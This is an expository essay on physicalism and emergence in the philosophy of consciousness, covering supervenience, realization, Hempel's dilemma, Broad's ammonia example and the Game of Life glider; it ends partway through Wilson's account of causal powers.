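# Physicalism, emergence and consciousness: the case for a physical mind and the limits of proving it

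## The claim that consciousness comes from the brain

The mind–body problem concerns how minds relate to bodies and to the rest of the physical world. The most widely held answer today is physicalism, the thesis that everything, including the mind, is physical or is nothing over and above the physical. Versions of it go back to the Greek philosopher Democritus, and it became the dominant view in philosophy and related sciences around the 1960s. Consciousness is the hardest case for physicalism. Hardly anyone doubts that conscious experience depends on the brain in some way, but people disagree about what kind of dependence this is and whether anyone can show that it is the kind physicalists need.

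### What "consciousness" means

In this debate, consciousness means having experiences. The more exact term is phenomenal consciousness, and philosophers often use Thomas Nagel's 1974 formula that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. There is something it is like to have a headache, taste coffee, or dread the monster in a nightmare.

In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that defining phenomenal consciousness by its parts or its function takes sides on questions that researchers still dispute. He defines it by examples instead, much as one might explain "furniture" by listing tables and chairs and then ruling out sinks and doors. His positive examples include sensations, mental images, vivid emotions and dreams. His negative examples include the growth of fingernails,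 the absorption of fat in the gut, and a person's readiness to answer "twenty-four" to "six times four" before anyone has asked. Phenomenal consciousness is the obvious feature that the first group has and the second lacks. The main merit of this definition is that it leaves open whether that feature is physical, which a definition shouldn't settle.

Schwitzgebel was answering Keith Frankish, an illusionist. Illusionists hold that experiences only seem to have a "what it is like" quality, and that the real task is to explain why people believe they do. Frankish argues that the concept of this quality either requires extravagant assumptions, such as infallible knowledge of one's own mind, or describes only some ordinary function of the brain. Schwitzgebel's examples require none of those assumptions, but they do require the items on the first list to have something important in common, which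 he admits is a substantive claim.

The word "consciousness" is also used for several things other than experience, and wakefulness is the easiest to mistake for it. Doctors call patients unconscious when they are not awake. But people have experiences while they dream, and some patients in a vegetative state open their eyes and go through cycles of sleep and waking with no outward sign of experiencing anything.

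Self-awareness is also something more than experience. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* gives the example of a cinema audience, whose members experience the film and may also be aware of themselves watching it. Someone absorbed in the plot can lose that self-awareness while still experiencing the film. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness* (2004), many animals and even young children may lack self-awareness if it requires an explicit concept of oneself. Lacking it would not mean that they feel no pain.

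Intelligence, finally, is the ability to learn, solve problems and use information. Feeling a headache doesn't require it. The brain also processes a good deal of information that we never experience. If an experimenter flashes a picture for a few milliseconds and immediately covers it with another, the viewer doesn't see the first picture, but it can still influence what the viewer does next.

It is less clear whether people can also experience more information than they can use. The philosopher Ned Block argued that phenomenal consciousness differs from what he called "access consciousness", the availability of information for reasoning, speech and the control of action. Much of the evidence goes back to a 1960 experiment by George Sperling, who briefly showed people three rows of four letters. When he asked for all the letters, they managed about four. When a tone, sounded after the letters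 had vanished, told them which row to report, they could report that row, whichever it was. One interpretation is that they had experienced all twelve letters but could hold on to only a few. But Sergent and de Vignemont (2026), in *Consciousness*, point out that events after a stimulus has gone can alter the conscious perception itself, so the tone may have helped to create the experience it seemed to reveal.

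### Three readings of a familiar sentence

Many scientists would readily accept the sentence "Consciousness emerges from brain circuits." The philosopher David Chalmers accepted something close to it in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, a 1995 paper that opposes physicalism. He wrote that experience is widely agreed to arise from a physical basis. People with opposed views can agree on the sentence because it has at least three meanings.

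On the identity reading, an experience is some activity in the brain. The standard comparison is with the temperature of a gas, which is the average kinetic energy of its molecules. "Emerges" is a poor verb for this relation because it suggests that the brain activity produces the experience as a separate thing. Pain is still real on the identity reading, just as water is still real now that we know it is H2O. The mind–body article in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that two things can be identical even if no one can explain one in the terms we use for the other.

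On the deduction reading, experience is a result of brain activity that a good enough reasoner could work out from the physical facts. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, illustrates this sort of result with cellular automata, grids of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. Some of these grids produce gliders, shapes that move across the grid. Few people would guess this from the rules alone, but anyone patient enough can derive it from the rules and the starting position. Philosophers call such results weakly emergent. The psychiatrist Todd Feinberg (2025), in *Neurobiological emergentism*, applies the idea to feeling, which he thinks the many interacting levels of a complex nervous system produce without any new laws of nature. Nobody has yet derived a feeling this way, and whether anybody could is heavily disputed.

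On the new-law reading, brain activity reliably produces experience, but only because nature contains an additional basic law linking the two. Chalmers, who defends this view, calls such laws psychophysical and expects them to be as basic as the fundamental laws of physics. Someone who knew every physical fact but no psychophysical law could not work out that anybody feels anything. This is strong emergence, and most philosophers count it as a rejection of physicalism because it adds a basic ingredient to nature that physics leaves out. Chalmers and Feinberg agree on this conflict, though Feinberg rejects strong emergence. Chalmers thinks that strong emergence, if it exists, shows the physicalist picture to be incomplete, and Feinberg thinks it leads inevitably to dualism.

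So a scientist who says that consciousness emerges from the brain has not yet said whether physicalism is true.

### The rivals of physicalism

Substance dualism is the view that minds are non-physical things. Its most famous defender, René Descartes, defined a substance as something that can exist independently of anything else. A haircut is not a substance, because it cannot exist without the hair, but Descartes thought that a mind could exist without its body. Property dualism is the more modest view that brains are physical things with non-physical conscious properties. The new-law reading is normally a version of property dualism.

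Idealists hold that reality is ultimately mental. Panpsychists hold that mentality is fundamental and present throughout the natural world, so consciousness in brains develops from something already in matter. Supporters of panpsychism see it as a middle way between physicalism and dualism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism*.

Some thinkers doubt that humans can settle the matter. Colin McGinn has suggested that the problem has a solution that our minds are not built to find. This claim about human limits is compatible with physicalism.

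The physicalism article in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes physicalism as a near-universal position within cognitive science and philosophy. For philosophers that looks too strong. In a 2020 survey, reported in the 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003), 51 percent of the professional philosophers who responded accepted or leaned towards physicalism about consciousness, 22 percent dualism and 8 percent panpsychism. The question did not list idealism. People who agree on physicalism can also disagree about which theory of consciousness is right. *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) cites a review that found more than 200 distinct approaches to explaining consciousness, with very different assumptions about what exists.

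### Possibility and necessity

Much of the argument depends on two distinctions that are easy to confuse. The first is between a priori and a posteriori truths. People can know an a priori truth, such as the fact that seven is a prime number, by reasoning alone. To know an a posteriori truth, such as the boiling point of water, they need observation or experiment.

The other distinction concerns whether things could have been otherwise. Philosophers describe this in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that everything might have been. There is a possible world in which Napoleon won at Waterloo, and presumably one in which gravity is stronger. A truth is metaphysically necessary if it holds in every possible world, including those with different laws of nature. Two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) are that whatever is red is coloured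 and that whatever is square takes up space. No change in the laws of physics would produce a colourless red thing. By contrast, the rule that nothing travels faster than light holds only in worlds with laws like ours.

Saul Kripke argued in the 1970s that some necessary truths are not a priori, and most philosophers now agree. Chemists had to discover that water is H2O. But given that it is, no possible world contains water made of anything else; a world whose lakes hold some other clear liquid has something that only looks like water. An identity physicalist can likewise say that pain might be a certain brain activity in every possible world, even though no amount of reasoning from the anatomy would reveal it.

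The three readings come apart on exactly these two points.

| Reading | Could reasoning alone lead from all the physical facts to the experience? | Where would an exact physical copy of our world contain the same experiences? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Perhaps not | In every possible world |
| Deduction | Yes, in principle | In every possible world |
| New law | No | Only where the psychophysical laws are like ours |

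Physicalists need "every possible world" in the last column. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, explains why with an image borrowed from Kripke, in which God has fixed every physical detail of the universe. If physicalism is true, God has nothing left to do, but if the new-law reading is true, God still has to add something before anyone feels anything.

### Proof, explanation and evidence

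If the premises of a deductive proof are true, its conclusion must be true, whereas evidence only makes a conclusion more or less probable. No sensible person doubts that smoking causes cancer, though it has not been proved in this strict sense. The usual case for physicalism also rests on evidence. The Open Encyclopedia's article on physicalism acknowledges that physicalists do not generally claim dualism is logically impossible. They claim that, as far as science can tell, it is false. Several of the best-known arguments against physicalism, however, are deductive, and the dispute over them is about whether their premises are true.

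Inference to the best explanation is a common way to reason from evidence. Someone wakes up to find the street wet. Rain would explain it, and so would a street-cleaning truck. If the roofs are wet too, rain is the better explanation because it accounts for both, whereas if a truck wet the street, the roofs would need a separate explanation. A known weakness of the method is that it picks the best of the explanations considered, which may not include the true one.

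The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. If a medical test comes out positive for 90 percent of people who have a disease and for 10 percent of people who do not, the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 90 divided by 10, or 9, in favour of disease.

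Suppose that 10 people in every 1,000 have the disease. The test will flag 9 of them, along with 99 of the 990 healthy people. Only 9 of the 108 people with a positive result are ill, or one in twelve, so a positive result does not make the disease 90 percent likely. The same calculation can be done with odds. The patient's odds of having the disease start at 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. Ill people are nine times as likely as healthy people to test positive, so a positive result multiplies those odds by 9, giving 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. Although the result is good evidence, it should raise a careful patient's credence, meaning a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1, only from 0.01 to about 0.08, because the disease is rare.

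If a medical test comes out positive equally often for the sick and the healthy, its likelihood ratio is 1, and the result tells us nothing about whether a patient is sick. Evidence about the brain can have the same limitation. If damage to a certain patch of cortex abolishes the experience of colour, that counts heavily against a mind that runs independently of the brain. But the likelihood ratio between the identity reading and the new-law reading is close to 1, because we would expect that result under both.

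## What it means to say that everything is physical

Physicalists, who say that everything is physical, have to explain what counts as physical and how everything must be related to it. Thales, the ancient Greek who supposedly held that everything is water, would likewise have had to explain what he meant by "water" and in what sense a horse or a thunderstorm is water.

In *From Materialism to Physicalism*, Melnyk uses "physical" in two senses. Electrons and gravity are physical in the narrow sense, because they belong to physics itself. Elephants, glaciers and (if physicalists are right) headaches are physical in a broad sense, meaning that they are nothing over and above narrowly physical things. Melnyk points out that physicists have no term for being an elephant or being a glacier, so physicalism would be false if it claimed that everything is physical in the narrow sense. Physicalists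 disagree a good deal about what "nothing over and above" means.

### How everything must be related to the physical

The philosopher David Lewis illustrated one answer with a dot-matrix picture, which consists of nothing but dots and blanks on a grid. Two such pictures can differ in symmetry or clutter only if they differ in at least one dot. A supervenes on B when there can be no difference in A without a difference in B, so the symmetry supervenes on the dots. Supervenience physicalists compare the physical facts to the dots and everything else, including every thought and pain, to patterns in them.

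Stated exactly, physicalism is true of our world if every possible world with the same physical facts and the same laws of physics is also the same in all other respects. But presumably some possible world contains everything physical in ours plus a few immaterial ghosts. Under this definition, that world would make physicalism false of ours, though the mere possibility of ghosts elsewhere shouldn't refute physicalism here. Loewer, in *From Physics to Physicalism* (2001), therefore adopts Frank Jackson's version, which considers only minimal physical duplicates of our world. These contain our physical facts, our laws of physics and whatever necessarily comes with them, but nothing else.

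This definition correctly counts the new-law reading as a rejection of physicalism, because a minimal physical duplicate of our world would lack the psychophysical laws.

The definition wrongly counts necessitation dualism as a form of physicalism. Necessitation dualism holds that mental properties are entirely distinct from physical ones but accompany them in every possible world. If this view is true, every minimal physical duplicate of our world contains the same experiences, so our world meets the definition. Kit Fine's example of Socrates and the set whose only member is Socrates shows how distinct things can necessarily occur together. The set exists in every possible world where Socrates does, but a set is a very different sort of thing from a man. Melnyk explains that supervenience is only a correlation across possible worlds, and a correlation can hold between things with quite different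 natures.

Some physicalists reply that necessitation dualism is impossible, because distinct things are never necessarily connected. That principle, which goes back to David Hume, is controversial, and Socrates and his set look like a counterexample to it. Loewer accepts that supervenience may not be quite enough for physicalism but thinks the gap matters little. He argues that anyone with good reason to believe in supervenience has good reason to accept physicalism, unless they also have reason to think that mental facts do not hold in virtue of physical ones. This is sensible advice about what to believe, but it doesn't define physicalism. Most specialists now treat supervenience as necessary for physicalism and look for a further condition.

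Identity is the obvious candidate, since nothing can differ in nature from itself. Identity claims come in two strengths, depending on whether they concern tokens or types. The word "noon" contains four letters if we count tokens, but two if we count types, n and o. Likewise, the headache someone had last Tuesday is a token, and headache is a type.

Token identity theorists hold that every particular thing or event is a physical thing or event, so that last Tuesday's headache was a particular episode in somebody's brain. This is too weak to amount to physicalism, because property dualists can agree that the headache was a physical event and add that it had a non-physical feel. It is also too strong, because physicalists can accept the existence of things that don't seem to be identical to any physical object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the United States Court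 of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit. The court is not its building, and it outlasts its judges.

Type identity theorists make the bolder claim that the property of being in pain is itself a physical property, such as a certain kind of activity in nerve cells. When U. T. Place proposed in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956) that consciousness might be a brain process, nearly all philosophers thought that logic alone ruled this out, since "consciousness" and "brain process" differ in meaning. Place replied that "is" can give a definition, as in "a square is an equilateral rectangle", or tell us what something consists of, as in "his table is an old packing case", which nobody could discover by thinking about the word "table". J. J. C. Smart defended the same view in 1959, largely on grounds of simplicity.

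If every property is a physical property, every form of dualism is false, including necessitation dualism. Multiple realizability, the possibility that physically different creatures share a mental state, is a problem for this view. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, pain might go with one type of physical state in humans and another in Martians. If pain is identical to the human type of state, a Martian without human nerve cells cannot be in pain, even if it is injured and screaming. In 1974, Jerry Fodor extended the argument to the properties studied in biology, psychology and other sciences outside physics. Few of these properties seem to match physical properties one to one.

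Identity theorists can answer that "pain" covers two properties, human pain and Martian pain, just as "jade" covers two minerals. This raises the question of what human and Martian pain have in common that makes both of them pain. The Martian example is hypothetical, and philosophers still dispute how much multiple realization there is among actual animals.

Realization physicalists hold that physically different things can be of the same kind because they do the same job. Melnyk (2007), in *A Case for Physicalism about the Human Mind*, uses the kidney as an example. For a kidney to exist is for something to exist that can filter blood, whatever it consists of and however it works. A dialysis machine would then count as a kidney too, though we wouldn't normally call it one. In human beings a very complex system of particles does this job, and so realizes the kidney. Similarly, pain might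 be the property of having some property that bodily damage typically causes, and that typically causes wincing, moaning and a desire for the damage to stop. One kind of nerve activity could do that job in us, and something else could do it in Martians.

Melnyk (2016), in *In Defense Of A Realization Formulation Of Physicalism*, sets out what it takes for a brain state to realize somebody's pain:

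1. Being in pain consists in being in some state or other that does a certain job.
2. It follows from the laws of physics and the physical circumstances that brain states of this kind do that job.
3. Those laws and circumstances actually hold.
4. The pain whose existence follows from these three facts is the very pain in question.

The second condition rules out dualism. If a brain state caused wincing only with the help of an immaterial spirit, it would still do the job of pain, but not because of physics alone, so it would not physically realize the pain.

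Realization physicalism avoids the earlier difficulties. It is compatible with multiple realizability because different things can do the same job. It also explains why the mental supervenes on the physical, which supervenience physicalists merely assert. On this view, there is nothing more to pain than a certain job getting done, so if the physical facts guarantee that it gets done, any physical duplicate of our world must contain the same pain. Daniel Stoljar objects that the properties mentioned in a job description, such as wincing, must be physical or realized. If they are realized, they have job descriptions of their own, and so on without end. Melnyk replies that the series stops at properties such as being an acid, whose job descriptions mention only physical properties.

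But all this depends on the first condition. Filtering blood is plausibly all there is to being a kidney, but it is much less clear that pain is only a matter of what it does, because pain also feels a certain way, and many philosophers doubt that the feeling can be defined by what it does. White (2018) argues that if they are right, any definition of realization loose enough to cover such feelings would be too weak to guarantee physicalism. Everything could then be physical or "realized" while physicalism was false. Realization physicalism about consciousness is therefore only as plausible as the claim that experiences can be defined by what they do.

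### What counts as physical

All these accounts use the word "physical" without defining it. The natural definition, whatever physicists find, runs into Hempel's dilemma, named after the philosopher of science Carl Hempel. If "physical" means what appears in today's physics, physicalism is probably false, because today's physics is incomplete and physicists have often had to replace their theories. If it means what will appear in a finished physics, nobody knows what physicalists are claiming. Their claim may even be empty, because a finished physics might include consciousness as a basic ingredient. McLaughlin (2024) raises this worry in *Wilson on Metaphysical Emergence*, saying that current physicists have no need to suppose that there are mental phenomena, but that the physics that is actually true of our world might include them.

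This affects the new-law reading because physicists might one day add Chalmers's psychophysical laws to their textbooks. If physics determines what counts as physical, his view would then become a version of physicalism without any change in its content.

Melnyk accepts that physicalism defined by today's physics is probably false, but denies that this is a reason to reject it. On his account, scientists who endorse a hypothesis need only think it more probable than its existing rivals. Someone who gives physicalism a probability of 0.3, its best rival 0.1, and leaves the rest for theories nobody has thought of yet could therefore endorse physicalism while thinking it probably false.

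Wilson (2005), in *On Characterizing the Physical*, objects that current physics cannot have even a low probability. It consists of general relativity, which covers gravity, and the Standard Model, which covers the other fundamental forces, and the two are inconsistent. An inconsistent set of claims has a probability of zero, no higher than any rival's. Wilson suggests that scientists instead believe their theories are on the right track. But a theory on the right track is close to the truth, and for fundamental physics the truth would have to be whatever a finished physics contains. The definition then depends again on the finished physics that Melnyk wanted to do without.

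One way to lower the risk is to rely on less of current physics. *Current Physics and "the Physical"* defines the physical by a core that has survived many changes of theory: conserved quantities such as energy, momentum and electric charge, the bodies that have them, and the forces through which bodies exchange them. This is much safer than relying on all of current physics, although even "bodies" may be too much, since Melnyk notes that fundamental physics might end up without particles. Definitions of this kind also have the awkward consequence that physicalism would be false if physicists discovered a new basic quantity that had nothing to do with minds, even though the discovery would not support dualism.

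A second group of philosophers therefore define the physical partly by what it is not. Montero and Papineau (2005), in *A defence of the via negativa argument for physicalism*, take "physical" to mean "not *sui generis* mental", that is, not mental in a basic way that doesn't consist in anything else. They need the qualification because the claim that pain is a physical state would contradict itself if "physical" meant "not mental at all". Wilson combines this idea with physics, defining an entity as physical if current or future physics treats it approximately accurately and it is not fundamentally mental. Physicalists then don't have to predict what physicists will find, except that it won't be fundamentally mental.

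The purely negative definition is too broad. Vitalists once believed that living things contain a special life force, which would count as physical by this definition because it isn't mental, though intuitively it isn't physical either. *Current Physics and "the Physical"* raises the same problem about astrological forces. Wilson's appeal to physics deals with many such cases, but Janice Dowell raises a different challenge to her definition. Dowell asks why consciousness wouldn't be physical if physicists discovered that quarks were conscious and consciousness took its place in a unified set of laws. She thinks that people mistake a very unlikely discovery for a contradiction in terms. Wilson answers that the concept is mainly used to state the mind–body problem, and that a "physicalism" compatible with conscious quarks would no longer be one side of that dispute. This seems right for the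 purposes of that dispute. Wilson is deciding how to use a word, but the decision is useful because it fits what both sides already think they disagree about.

Structuralists instead define the physical by the vocabulary of physical theories. Bertrand Russell suggested in 1927 that these theories describe the world in purely logical and mathematical terms, and recent structuralists, including Chalmers, also allow terms for causes and laws. On this view, physicists may replace every particle and field in their theories, but they will always describe what they find in these terms. Stoljar objects that this vocabulary is too limited. Physics is about mass, energy and electrons, and it is far from obvious that anyone can say everything physicists know about electrons without a word like "electron".

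Other philosophers do not treat physicalism as a claim about what exists. Some treat it as an attitude of deference to physics rather than a thesis. Gyenis (2025), in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*, keeps it as a thesis, but one about which situations scientists can tell apart. Two boxes of gas can have the same pressure, temperature and volume even though their molecules move differently. A physicist can tell these boxes apart using statistical mechanics but not using thermodynamics. But whenever two boxes differ in pressure or temperature, their molecules differ too. In this sense thermodynamics supervenes on statistical mechanics. Empirical structure physicalism is the claim that all the current sciences outside physics, including psychology, supervene in the same way on current physics and will still do so on future physics.

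The claim can be true even if current physics is incomplete, because it concerns only the differences physicists can detect, not their account of what exists. It also does not depend on guessing what future physics will contain. Gyenis argues that physicists have so far not given up a theory when doing so would have made them lose the ability to tell two situations apart, and that they are unlikely to start. If psychologists today can detect no difference that physicists miss, psychologists using today's methods will not detect one in the future either.

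To make the claim plausible, Gyenis imagines two isolated rooms, each with a woman who has never seen red. Physicists can detect no difference between the rooms over ten minutes. Five minutes in, a beep sounds in both, and three minutes later a loudspeaker asks each woman whether her knowledge of red has changed since the beep. If one says yes and the other no, their voices move the air differently, so the rooms differ physically after all. Any other test a psychologist might use would also leave a physical trace.

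A dualist will object that the two women might give the same answer even though one has an experience that the other lacks. Gyenis concedes that this is logically possible but recommends low confidence in any difference that no scientific theory can register. That is a fair reply to someone who believes that two physically identical people in our world have different experiences. But defenders of the new-law reading expect a physical copy to lack the experience only in worlds with other laws, so they can accept all of empirical structure physicalism and remain dualists. Gyenis avoids Hempel's dilemma, but the resulting thesis no longer separates physicalists from one of their main opponents.

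### What would count against physicalism

What would refute physicalism depends on which of these definitions a physicalist adopts. Supervenience physicalism would be false if two people were physically identical but felt different things. Nobody could check two people that thoroughly, but a mind that kept working while its brain did nothing would be close enough to a refutation, and it would refute token identity as well. Type identity is easier to test. If neuroscientists established that humans and octopuses both feel pain but share no relevant type of nerve activity, the claim that pain is a single physical property would be hard to defend. Supervenience and realization physicalism would be unaffected.

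Discoveries about the causes of behaviour could threaten realization physicalism. Melnyk allows that scientists may yet find overwhelming evidence that organs, cells or even molecules have causal powers that known physical forces cannot explain. Because he defines the physical by roughly current physics, this would count against his physicalism even if the new powers had nothing to do with the mind. Wilson would count a new force as physical if physicists could describe it and it neither had nor produced basic mentality, but would take a basic force of will to refute physicalism even if physicists wrote equations for it. Montero and Papineau would also count basic mental causes as a refutation, and they point out that no empirical investigation has found any so far.

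The structural definition is harder to test by experiment. It would be wrong about what is physical if physics turned out to need non-structural terms. Physicalism defined this way would be false if structural facts did not determine some feature of experience, but the case for this would have to rest on an argument about what structure can explain.

Empirical structure physicalism is the hardest version to refute. Refuting it would require two situations that psychologists could distinguish and physicists could not, but Gyenis argues that every psychological measurement ends in a physical difference, such as a sound or a mark on paper. Even a soul that moved someone's tongue would not seem to refute the thesis, since a moving tongue is a physical event.

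If scientists never find a mental difference without a physical one, they will have good evidence that the mental supervenes on the physical in worlds with our laws of nature. But supervenience physicalists also make a claim about worlds with other laws, which scientists cannot observe.

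## Weak and strong emergence

Emergentists agree with physicalists that, in our world, people never differ mentally without also differing physically. They disagree with physicalists, and often with one another, about why. Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of emergence by what someone could work out from lower-level facts, such as facts about particles or nerve cells. A higher-level phenomenon is weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level. It is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the facts about it from the lower-level facts, even in principle. Strongly emergent phenomena would normally be unexpected too, so the label "weak" is most useful for cases that are surprising but deducible.

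### A glider and a smell

Chalmers's gliders come from the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. Its board is an unlimited grid of square cells, each of which is on or off and has eight neighbours. Only two rules determine each step. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise goes off. A cell that is off comes on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise stays off.

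```
Start    Step 1   Step 2   Step 3   Step 4
.#..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..#.     #.#.     ..#.     .#..     ..#.
###.     .##.     #.#.     ..##     ...#
....     .#..     .##.     .##.     .###
```

In the starting pattern, the lone cell in the top row and the left-hand cell in the row of three each have only one neighbour that is on, so they go off. The other three cells that are on have two or three neighbours that are on, so they stay on. The cell directly above the left end of the row of three and the cell directly below its middle are off but have exactly three neighbours that are on, so they come on. This gives the pattern at step 1. After three more steps the original shape is back, one cell further down and one cell further to the right.

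The same steps will repeat, so the shape will travel diagonally across the grid forever unless it runs into something. No rule is about movement, and no cell changes place, yet the rules and the starting pattern account for the movement without any further law. Chalmers grants that this sort of emergence depends partly on the observer, since it involves what people find interesting and hard to deduce. Someone who could run the grid in her head might not find gliders surprising.

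The classic example of strong emergence is the smell of ammonia. In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925), C. D. Broad started with a typical statement from a chemistry book, that nitrogen and hydrogen combine when an electric discharge passes through a mixture of the two. The resulting compound has three atoms of hydrogen to one of nitrogen, and is a gas that dissolves readily in water and has a pungent smell. Broad then imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and see the structure of atoms as easily as we see haystacks.

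If the laws governing atoms are enough to explain chemistry, the archangel could deduce everything in the statement except the smell. It could work out how ammonia would affect the lining of the nose and the olfactory nerves. But it could not know that a smell would accompany these changes, let alone which smell, unless somebody told it or it had smelled ammonia itself.

Broad defended this by comparing colours with movements. Anyone who understands space and motion can describe a movement that nobody has ever seen by giving a direction and a speed, but thinking about colour in general can't lead us to sky-blue in this way. Even if we knew that colours go with vibrations of some kind, we would have to look to find out which vibration goes with sky-blue.

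This is a good reason to think that the archangel lacks the concept of the smell, but it is less clear that the smell must be something extra in the world. A physicalist can reply that the archangel knows about the smell under a neural description and lacks only the way of thinking about it that comes from having smelled it. The thought experiments about Mary (a scientist who has never seen colour) and zombies (physical copies of us without experiences) are attempts to rule out this reply.

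### What strong emergence adds to physics

If Broad is right about ammonia, a complete account of nature needs something like Chalmers's psychophysical laws. Broad had a similar idea and called laws that connect one level of organization with the next "trans-ordinal". A law could link brain activity to the smell of ammonia without changing how any particle moves.

All this is compatible with consciousness depending completely on the brain. The Earth's mass and our distance from its centre determine how strongly the Earth pulls on us, but only because there is a law of gravity. Someone who knew the mass and the distance but not the law could not work out the pull. Chalmers thinks the state of a person's brain likewise determines what the person experiences, but only because there are psychophysical laws.

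Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. He argues that an ideal reasoner who knew every physical fact and every fact about consciousness could deduce all the facts of chemistry, biology and economics. He allows that the laws of chemistry may not follow from the laws of physics alone, but someone who knew where every atom was at every moment would presumably also know where all the molecules were.

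### What happened to chemistry

Broad thought chemistry offered the most plausible example of emergent behaviour. He argued that to predict what a whole will do, we need to know both how its parts behave separately and how those behaviours combine. Two taps that each deliver a known amount of water per minute may not deliver the sum when both are open, because they may share a pipe. For forces, physicists had found a single rule of combination that worked in every case they tested, so someone who had never seen a clock could predict how one would run from its springs and wheels.

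Chemists had no such rule. Nothing they knew about oxygen by itself, or in its other compounds, gave them any reason to expect it to combine with hydrogen. They could learn the properties of silver chloride only by studying the compound itself. Broad concluded that the law connecting this compound with silver and chlorine was, as far as anyone knew, "unique and ultimate". He thought the same might be true of living bodies, in which case biologists could reject mechanism without believing in an "entelechy", a special component that vitalists thought only living things had.

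Broad was the last major figure in a movement now known as British emergentism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, John Stuart Mill set out its basic idea in 1843, and George Henry Lewes was the first to use the word "emergence" for it, in 1875. In 1920 Samuel Alexander wrote that we must accept emergent qualities with "natural piety", because they cannot be explained.

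Quantum mechanics then supplied what Broad's chemists lacked. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London applied it to two hydrogen atoms, each of which has one proton and one electron. Because electrons are identical, the theory combines both ways of assigning one electron to each nucleus. If the electrons have opposite spins, this combination makes them more likely to be between the nuclei, and the pair of atoms has less energy than two separate atoms. The distance between the nuclei at which the energy is lowest is the length of the bond. Heitler and London calculated a bond much weaker than the measured one, but later calculations agreed with the measurement. None of these calculations needed a law that applied only to hydrogen molecules.

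The Sage Encyclopaedia of the Mind's *Emergence* (2013) explains how such a deduction works, using the example of why water holds together so well. Water boils at 100°C, whereas hydrogen sulphide, which is chemically similar, boils at about −60°C. The deduction has two stages:

1. Describe the property by what it does. To be cohesive is to have parts that attract one another.
2. Find something physical that does this, and explain how. Because of their shape, water molecules have a positive and a negative side, so by the ordinary law of electrical attraction they pull on one another. Hydrogen sulphide molecules do not form these bonds.

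Once we know this, we have fully explained why water is cohesive. Emergentists about consciousness think the first stage fails for experiences, because a description of what pain does seems to leave out that it hurts.

Hendry's *The Physicists, the Chemists and the Pragmatics of Explanation* quotes Paul Dirac's 1929 claim that the laws behind all of chemistry were already known. However, the shapes of molecules pose a well-known difficulty. Acetone and propionaldehyde, which Broad mentioned, contain the same numbers of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen atoms in different arrangements. Scerri's *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure* explains that compounds like these have the same Hamiltonian, the mathematical expression from which physicists calculate a system's possible energies. Chemists therefore can't tell from the Hamiltonian alone which of the two molecules they have,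 and in practice they specify the arrangement themselves.

Hendry takes this as evidence that molecular structure is strongly emergent. His test, which *The strong emergence of molecular structure* quotes, is whether a system would behave differently if the more basic laws governing its material determined its behaviour. *Open questions on emergence in chemistry* describes the question as far from settled. But even if Hendry is right, the disputed feature is an arrangement of atoms in space, which is very different from a smell.

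Historians also disagree about whether quantum mechanics ended British emergentism. McLaughlin argued in 1992 that it did. Hilbert and Sartenaer reply in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism* that philosophers had already attacked the doctrine as incoherent and unscientific, and that early quantum physicists were often friendly to it. Niels Bohr, for example, wrote in 1933 that biologists must take the existence of life as an elementary fact that cannot be explained. This dispute is about why people changed their minds, and it does not affect whether Heitler and London had explained the bond.

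This history gives physicalists some encouragement. Broad could see no way to get from the elements to their compounds because the right physics did not yet exist. People who see no way to get from the brain to experience may be in the same position. The history also makes strong emergence look less natural than it did in 1925. A basic law for consciousness would be unremarkable if every compound had its own basic law, but Chalmers's psychophysical laws would be the only ones of their kind.

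But Broad had already distinguished chemistry from smell. He wrote that it is always possible that apparent emergence in the physical realm is due to our ignorance of microscopic structure or our weakness at mathematics, but he denied that this could be true of smells and colours. Quantum mechanics has given us something like his archangel's knowledge of ammonia, and still no one can deduce the smell. Chalmers expects every science to succeed in this way except in explaining experience, so the explanation of chemical bonding does little to decide between him and the physicalists. It counts heavily only against emergentists who expected new basic laws throughout nature.

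### Emergence as causal power

Suppose Broad's archangel watches a woman sniff a bottle of ammonia. If it can predict from physics alone that she will jerk her head back and say "How horrible!", the smell seems to make no difference to what happens. If it can't, because the smell itself makes her recoil, then physics leaves out a cause of her behavior as well as the quality of the smell. Chalmers's definition covers both possibilities. He is confident that consciousness is an emergent quality but does not know whether it has effects of its own.

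Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, uses such effects as the test. A feature's causal powers are what it enables its possessor to do. A magnet attracts pins because it is magnetic, but it falls when dropped because it has mass. Wilson starts from a problem the philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised about thirst, which depends on a brain state. If that brain state is enough to make someone reach for a glass of water, thirst seems to play no part in causing the reaching, unless the reaching has two complete causes, as a window's breaking does when two rocks hit it at once and either would have been enough to break it.

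Wilson thinks there are exactly two ways to make thirst both real and effective:

- **Weak emergence:** thirst has some, but not all, of the powers of the brain state on which it depends.
- **Strong emergence:** thirst has at least one power that the brain state lacks.

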